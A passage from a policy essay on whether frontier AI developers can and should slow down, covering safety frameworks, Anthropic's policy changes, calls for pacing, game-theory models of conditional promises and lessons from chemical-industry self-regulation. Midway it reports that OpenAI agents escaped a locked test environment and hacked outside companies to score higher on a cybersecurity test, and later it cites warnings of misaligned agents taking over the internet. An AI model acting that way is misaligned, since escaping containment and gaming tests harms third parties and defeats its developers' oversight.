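| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul | No development or release if risk could not be kept below limits each company set |
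| July 2025 | Code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, voluntary | Go ahead only if risk was acceptable under the company's own criteria |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53, binding on large developers | No duty to pause, but a duty to publish a safety framework and follow it |

Within two years, the language of thresholds and matching safeguards had spread through most of the industry and into law, but the duty to stop had not spread as widely. California's law requires companies to keep their published promises but lets them decide what to promise, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

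Developers also changed their conduct, mostly when releasing models. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached level 3 for biological weapons, so it turned on the stronger protections, including filters that block dangerous answers. Shortly before, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against some employees with access to them. In July OpenAI treated a new agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, as a high biological risk and added comparable safeguards. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, yet it released its Grok 4 model that July without a safety report and did not publish one until August.

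Until then, no developer had announced that it had stopped training a model because the model crossed one of these thresholds. The frameworks seem to have led to better filters and more testing, which add to a product's cost but don't take it off the market.

### Adjusting to less careful rivals

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless pursuit of dangerous AI. In October 2024 the company added a note that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, under which it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

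The argument for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival is that someone else will do it anyway. If a rival's unprotected model already helps people plan attacks, a second one adds less danger than the first. But companies can use this argument to lower their standards in turn, much as the scrupulous traders in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment went ahead because they expected others to. OpenAI set conditions that would slow this decline. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. If every company kept to the last condition, no two could each use the other's weaker safeguards to justify their own.

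On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever safeguards fell behind. Hegseth issued his ultimatum over the company's military terms the same day, but that was a separate dispute. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised regular public risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a published list of safety goals.

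Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had not produced the clear thresholds it had hoped for, because a model could pass the simple tests without anyone knowing how dangerous it was. The US government had not made rules that applied to all developers. Some of the higher safeguards, such as protecting weights against the best-funded governments, were probably beyond any single company. And if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone.

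Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a fixed line, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. Others saw a company with huge revenue at stake abandoning the promise that had set it apart.

Both readings can be right. Replacement is a serious problem for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, and Anthropic's argument about it is sound but incomplete. The argument was just as sound in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise knowing that it had competitors. The new condition is also easy to avoid meeting, because in a close race any developer can honestly doubt that it is leading. By early 2026, the written norm was closer to stopping if the others stopped.

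### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, six weeks after giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic again held back a model. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because attackers could have used its ability to find software flaws. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

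Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 partner organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. This was selective adoption, since Anthropic allowed one use of the model and declined to put it on general sale.

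A week later OpenAI offered a cybersecurity version of its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted defenders. It had started vetting such users in February, so it had not simply copied Anthropic. Governments took up the idea as well. By August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

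Restricted access has come closer to being an industry norm than pausing has, probably because the developer gives up much less. It keeps its model and its most important customers, and continues training the next model. Restricted access gives defenders a head start only until another developer releases something similar without restrictions.

### From a staff letter to a call for slowing

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The company warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight.

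On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No safety framework had previously led to such a pause. The prisoner's dilemma is that every laboratory might be better off if all of them slowed down, but each gains by continuing regardless of what the others do.

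Employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted more than 1,200 signers the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signers wanted mechanisms ready for future use and were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

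In August, OpenAI delayed the development and release of new models over concerns about security and alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developers intend), according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. Siegler compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, as Cook-Deegan had done with the gene-splicing pause, but pointed out that the laboratories had no formal agreement. Race officials wave the flag for every driver, and NIH had similar power over biologists, but nobody had it over the AI companies.

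In his essay of September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter had, arguing that developers should already be slowing down. He had thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Amodei said this was now happening across the industry.

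Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of development. He also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Embedded evaluators address the weakness that DuPont's promise and the safety frameworks share. Anthropic's own risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

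Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday. Agreeing on what to do was harder. Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to accept one.

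### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut raised $81 billion, Amodei published a second essay. He revealed that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give Anthropic time to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic thus delayed training on its own nine months after it dropped its promise to do so.

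Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that his group at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, calculated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with their existing models while the next one waits.

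Amodei also announced an experiment that Lifland rated more highly. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research that makes future models more capable. Lifland's group estimated that if the company did this throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimated would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges. A wait that only Anthropic observed would achieve less, since a rival close behind could reach the same point first.

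Outsiders cannot yet check how much Anthropic gave up. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of their training. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee could expose it. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be harder to explain as an ordinary gap between models.

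### What the companies asked Washington for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, admit embedded evaluators and observe a waiting period. The government could also block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

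Altman published his own proposal within hours. He wanted limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, with the limits rising as confidence in safety grows, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). He also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A waiting period is easier to enforce than such a limit, because an inspector only has to check dates in the company's records, while there is no agreed measure of how smart a model is relative to people. Altman proposed a rule for the future, whereas Amodei had also reported a delay already under way.

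*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind asked for strict limits at the same time. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) also includes Microsoft among the companies asking for limits.

Some critics thought the proposals were too weak. Lifland supported the evaluators, the testing and the wait, but argued that making the risk very small would require slowing AI development for many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. He would also rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research than follow Amodei's plan to block models with inadequate safeguards, which depends on contested judgments about each model.

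Opponents in Washington thought Amodei's proposals went too far. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. The charge fits the audits and risk assessments better than the waiting period. Audits and risk assessments cost a small newcomer proportionately more than they cost Anthropic, but the waiting period would mostly restrain the leaders because it covers only models significantly more capable than existing ones. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. This accurately describes the White House's response but overlooks the other laboratories' support.

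Trump and six AI companies had already signed a milder, voluntary accord on September 29, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says it encouraged steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A month later, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders.

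Congress had moved slowly as well. On July 23 two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. It would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties resemble the first two of Amodei's elements, but the bill's published summary includes neither a waiting period nor a power to block training. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. At the start of December Amodei was still asking for a federal law.

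Several states already had laws on frontier AI, and the legislators behind three of them urged the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor that states can build on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the law. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, however, wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If Congress passes their version, a national rule on audits could replace stricter ones in the states that acted first.

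## Should a safety-focused AI developer stay at the frontier to shape its rules?

Amodei could ask Congress for rules on frontier models with some authority because his company, Anthropic, builds them. People who worry about AI disagree about whether that authority justifies building the models. Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company among the leaders could make the whole industry safer. Critics think it mostly added another fast competitor to the race. As a middle course, a developer could promise to hold back if its rivals do.

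### The argument for taking part

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for staying at the frontier mainly because safety research needs large models. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, so a safety team with small models could not study them. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to criticize and improve its own answers. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need them to prove it. The 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, adds that careful developers who paused alone "would lose their ability to do safety research".

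Amodei also argues that Anthropic can influence the industry, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Good practices also attract researchers whom rivals want. When someone joins because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

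The research argument works only if developers can learn things from frontier models that they can't learn from slightly older ones, and if outsiders could not learn the same things. The agents that attacked Hugging Face support the first condition, since no 2023 model could have behaved that way. The second is more doubtful. METR, which does not train frontier models, investigated those agents, and Amodei cited its work when he explained in September why the industry should slow down. But METR presumably relied on records that OpenAI let it see, and a company can refuse that access.

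Safety research also justifies being near the frontier more than it justifies leading it. Anthropic spent most of a year doing safety research on a version of Claude that it did not sell. It probably could not have continued that way for long, because frontier models are expensive and sales pay for them.

Building frontier models gives a company credibility with lawmakers only if they value its knowledge more than they distrust its motives. Sacks dismissed Amodei's November proposals as regulatory capture, and Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI. A company is most believable when it asks for a rule that would restrain it more than others. For Anthropic, a waiting period for the most capable models would be such a rule.

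Hiring pressure can push a rival to adopt a practice only if the practice costs less than losing the researchers. Suppose a rival loses ten researchers a year because it lacks some practice, and it values each at $5 million. It loses $50 million a year, so it will adopt the practice if that costs $20 million a year. If the practice is a delay that costs $1 billion, the rival would have to be losing 200 researchers a year to justify it. This may be why safety policies and filters spread through the industry while stopping did not. Amodei is the only source for the hiring effect, and his essay does not name the practices that rivals copied.

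He admits that while a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, its lead also speeds up the field. He thinks the strategy still works for a company that is not in front, but less well.

### The argument for staying out

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that developers are under more pressure to neglect safety when the leaders are close together. A leader with a rival just behind it loses its place if it stops to test, so a careful newcomer that catches up can make every leader hurry, including itself. A reader raised a similar objection in a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, writing that the end result looked like "an accelerated race". The reader argued that even a one-in-three chance of AI safety being close to unsolvable is a lot to be accelerating toward.

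Anthropic's defenders can reply that several companies were already racing. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was still withholding Claude, although rumors of Claude may have hurried OpenAI. This is the replacement argument again, and it is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. To hold both, defenders have to believe that without Anthropic, AI would have advanced almost as fast but rivals would not have adopted the same safety practices. That is plausible, because customers pay for models and mostly can't see safety work. But METR and the British government were also pressing developers to write safety policies in 2023, so some of that influence would have existed anyway.

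Critics also argue that commercial pressure changes a company from within. Some early supporters say Anthropic's leaders led them to expect that it would not push the frontier, but the company later released models that it said advanced the frontier. The promise to pause is a clearer example. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A forum discussion of that essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long opposed building superhuman AI, as saying he would probably feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

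Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had hoped that company policies would become a minimum for regulation if politicians took the risk seriously, and would be the best thing available if they did not. A reader on LessWrong quoted an earlier explanation of such policies, which promised to delay AI development "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless others are not delaying". Anthropic's 2023 policy supports this objection, because its only exception was for an extreme emergency.

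Anthropic has since given up revenue to keep its limits on military use and has delayed training its next model, so commercial pressure has not removed all its scruples. But the company has also made its general promises easier to keep, and those were supposed to hold when a particular sacrifice became too great.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. One reason not to rely on this is that, as the company warned in its 2023 essay, the worst case might look like the best case until models become very powerful, and the signs might then be sudden and hard to spot. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

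People outside the industry can campaign without a conflict of interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower one, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Karpf does not think the industry should police itself. Outsiders can take some encouragement from John Andrews, who was not a match manufacturer but helped win the American law against white phosphorus. However, he also needed Diamond's patented substitute, which only a manufacturer could release.

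The critics' objection to Anthropic leading the race is stronger than their objection to it taking part. Doing research and setting an example justify a position a few months behind the leaders, where a company puts less pressure on them to speed up. But the need to earn revenue and recruit staff pulls Anthropic toward the front.

### Promising to wait if others do

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, treat responsible development as a problem of cooperation between companies. A company cooperates if it keeps its safety work at an acceptable level and defects if it cuts that work to go faster. Let p be the probability, in its own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then rational if

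p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect.

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to wait two months before using a new model to build the next one. The numbers in the table are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. T is a developer's payoff if it races while the other waits.

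| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | 2, 2 |

If T is 5, waiting is rational for A when 6p > 5p + 2(1 − p), so p must be more than two-thirds. Both companies prefer waiting together to any other outcome, and only the fear of waiting alone stops them. If A promises to wait if B does, and each can see what the other is doing, B gets 6 by waiting and 2 by racing, so both wait.

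If T is 8, the condition becomes 6p > 6p + 2, which is never true. Each company now does better by racing, no matter what it expects the other to do, so trust does not help. B can accept A's conditional promise, race in secret and collect 8.

The promise can hold if A detects cheating quickly. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the two months and A starts racing as soon as it finds out that B has cheated. If A finds out after a fraction f of the time, B gets 8f + 2(1 − f), which is less than 6 if f is below two-thirds, or about 40 days. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help A find out sooner. He calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But the calculation fails if a short head start is worth nearly the whole prize, as it might be when AI is building better AI. Askell and colleagues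 warn that very rapid progress could turn development into a game with no later rounds in which to punish a cheat.

A large enough penalty makes waiting the better choice even if companies don't trust each other. If a law fined any company 3 for racing, racing would yield 5 against a rival that waits and −1 against one that races. Waiting would then be better at every value of p, as it would under any fine above 2.

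Shared fear also helps. If, in the version where T is 5, both companies come to think that racing each other is as bad as being left behind, the 2 in the last cell becomes 0 and any trust at all is enough. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of rival companies supported Amodei's September essay within two days. The attack on Hugging Face may have made them see racing this way, which would help explain their support.

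If a third developer races regardless, A and B might get only 1 each by waiting together, less than the 2 they get by racing. The condition therefore has to cover every developer close enough to gain from the others' delay. Amodei recognizes this. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, but the rest of his September plan depends on rivals and China, and he notes that some coordination is legally difficult without government support.

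The conditional promises developers have made are vaguer than the one in the example. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI would presumably have judged which projects qualified. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends safeguards for the whole industry that the company will "strive to advance" but won't adopt unconditionally, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A promise like this can change what a rival does only if the rival knows exactly what would trigger it and who would check.

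### Standards without penalties in the chemical industry

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to join. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

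In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

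Companies that polluted more than was typical for their line of business were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so their evidence that the program did not help is stronger than their evidence that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind its competitors.

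Later research found worse results for pollution and better results for safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69.3%, though another method gave an estimate of only 0.66. One possible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and workers, while neighbors bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, AI developers may be better at stopping agents that damage their own systems than at preventing harm to everyone else.

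The association answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a security program with "third-party verification" (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report as saying that the study had directly helped the program achieve its promise. The results don't support this. Outside certification became compulsory in 2005, and Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

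The American nuclear power industry did better with a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute had fewer companies to watch, and regulation kept them from competing as hard. It could also report a bad plant to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that voluntary standards may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders".

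AI safety frameworks look more like Responsible Care, because each developer chooses its own limits and mostly judges for itself whether it has kept to them. Embedded evaluators would see much more than a visiting certifier does. But judging by Responsible Care, inspection is probably not enough when nobody can punish the violations inspectors find. No federal regulator in the United States can yet shut down a training run.

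### How far the older cases apply

AI moves much faster than the older technologies did. The Salvation Army's match factory opened 17 years before Britain banned white phosphorus matches, and SC Johnson gave up CFCs 12 years before the Montreal Protocol. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the coding at the leading AI companies in only four years. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet. If an industry takes ten years to follow a firm's example, that may be too late. But norms that require little sacrifice have also spread faster in AI. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did.

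Because there are few frontier developers, each one should be harder to replace than one match factory among many, and an agreement should be easier to police, as it was in nuclear power. But a developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing, unlike a box of matches. If one developer withdraws a model, its rivals can serve those customers as soon as they have enough computing power to run their own models.

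Computing power is scarce, but chip makers and cloud companies control most of the supply, and AI developers are mostly buyers. If a cautious developer abstained, other buyers would probably take most of the chips it did not order, as in the earlier example of a market with nearly full factories.

Controlling computing power also becomes less effective over time at preventing any given level of danger. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, cites a projection that the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Anthropic reportedly came close to that scale with Claude 3.7 in early 2025 for a few tens of millions of dollars. A government could therefore slow the leading developers for a while by restricting chips, but it would have to keep lowering its computing threshold to stop others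 from reaching the same capabilities later.

In most of the older cases, people changed the rules after they had seen the harm. Photographs of matchworkers' ruined faces helped Andrews, and the loss of ozone over Antarctica came before the treaty on CFCs. Waiting for harm does not work if the first serious harm is irreversible. Askell and colleagues note that courts can't make a company pay for a catastrophe larger than everything it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is also a much weaker deterrent. The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens the case for holding back, but it also strengthens Anthropic's case for studying frontier models, provided that the study produces a warning before the harm and the company acts on it.

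Governments had little need for hairspray or strike-anywhere matches, and they could ban the harmful ingredient in each once manufacturers had a substitute. But they wanted phosphorus grenades in 1915 and AI models in 2026, and both times they pressured the company that refused. Amodei himself argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. If American developers agree to wait, they are also deciding how far ahead of China the United States will be, so the US government will probably want a say in whether they keep the agreement.
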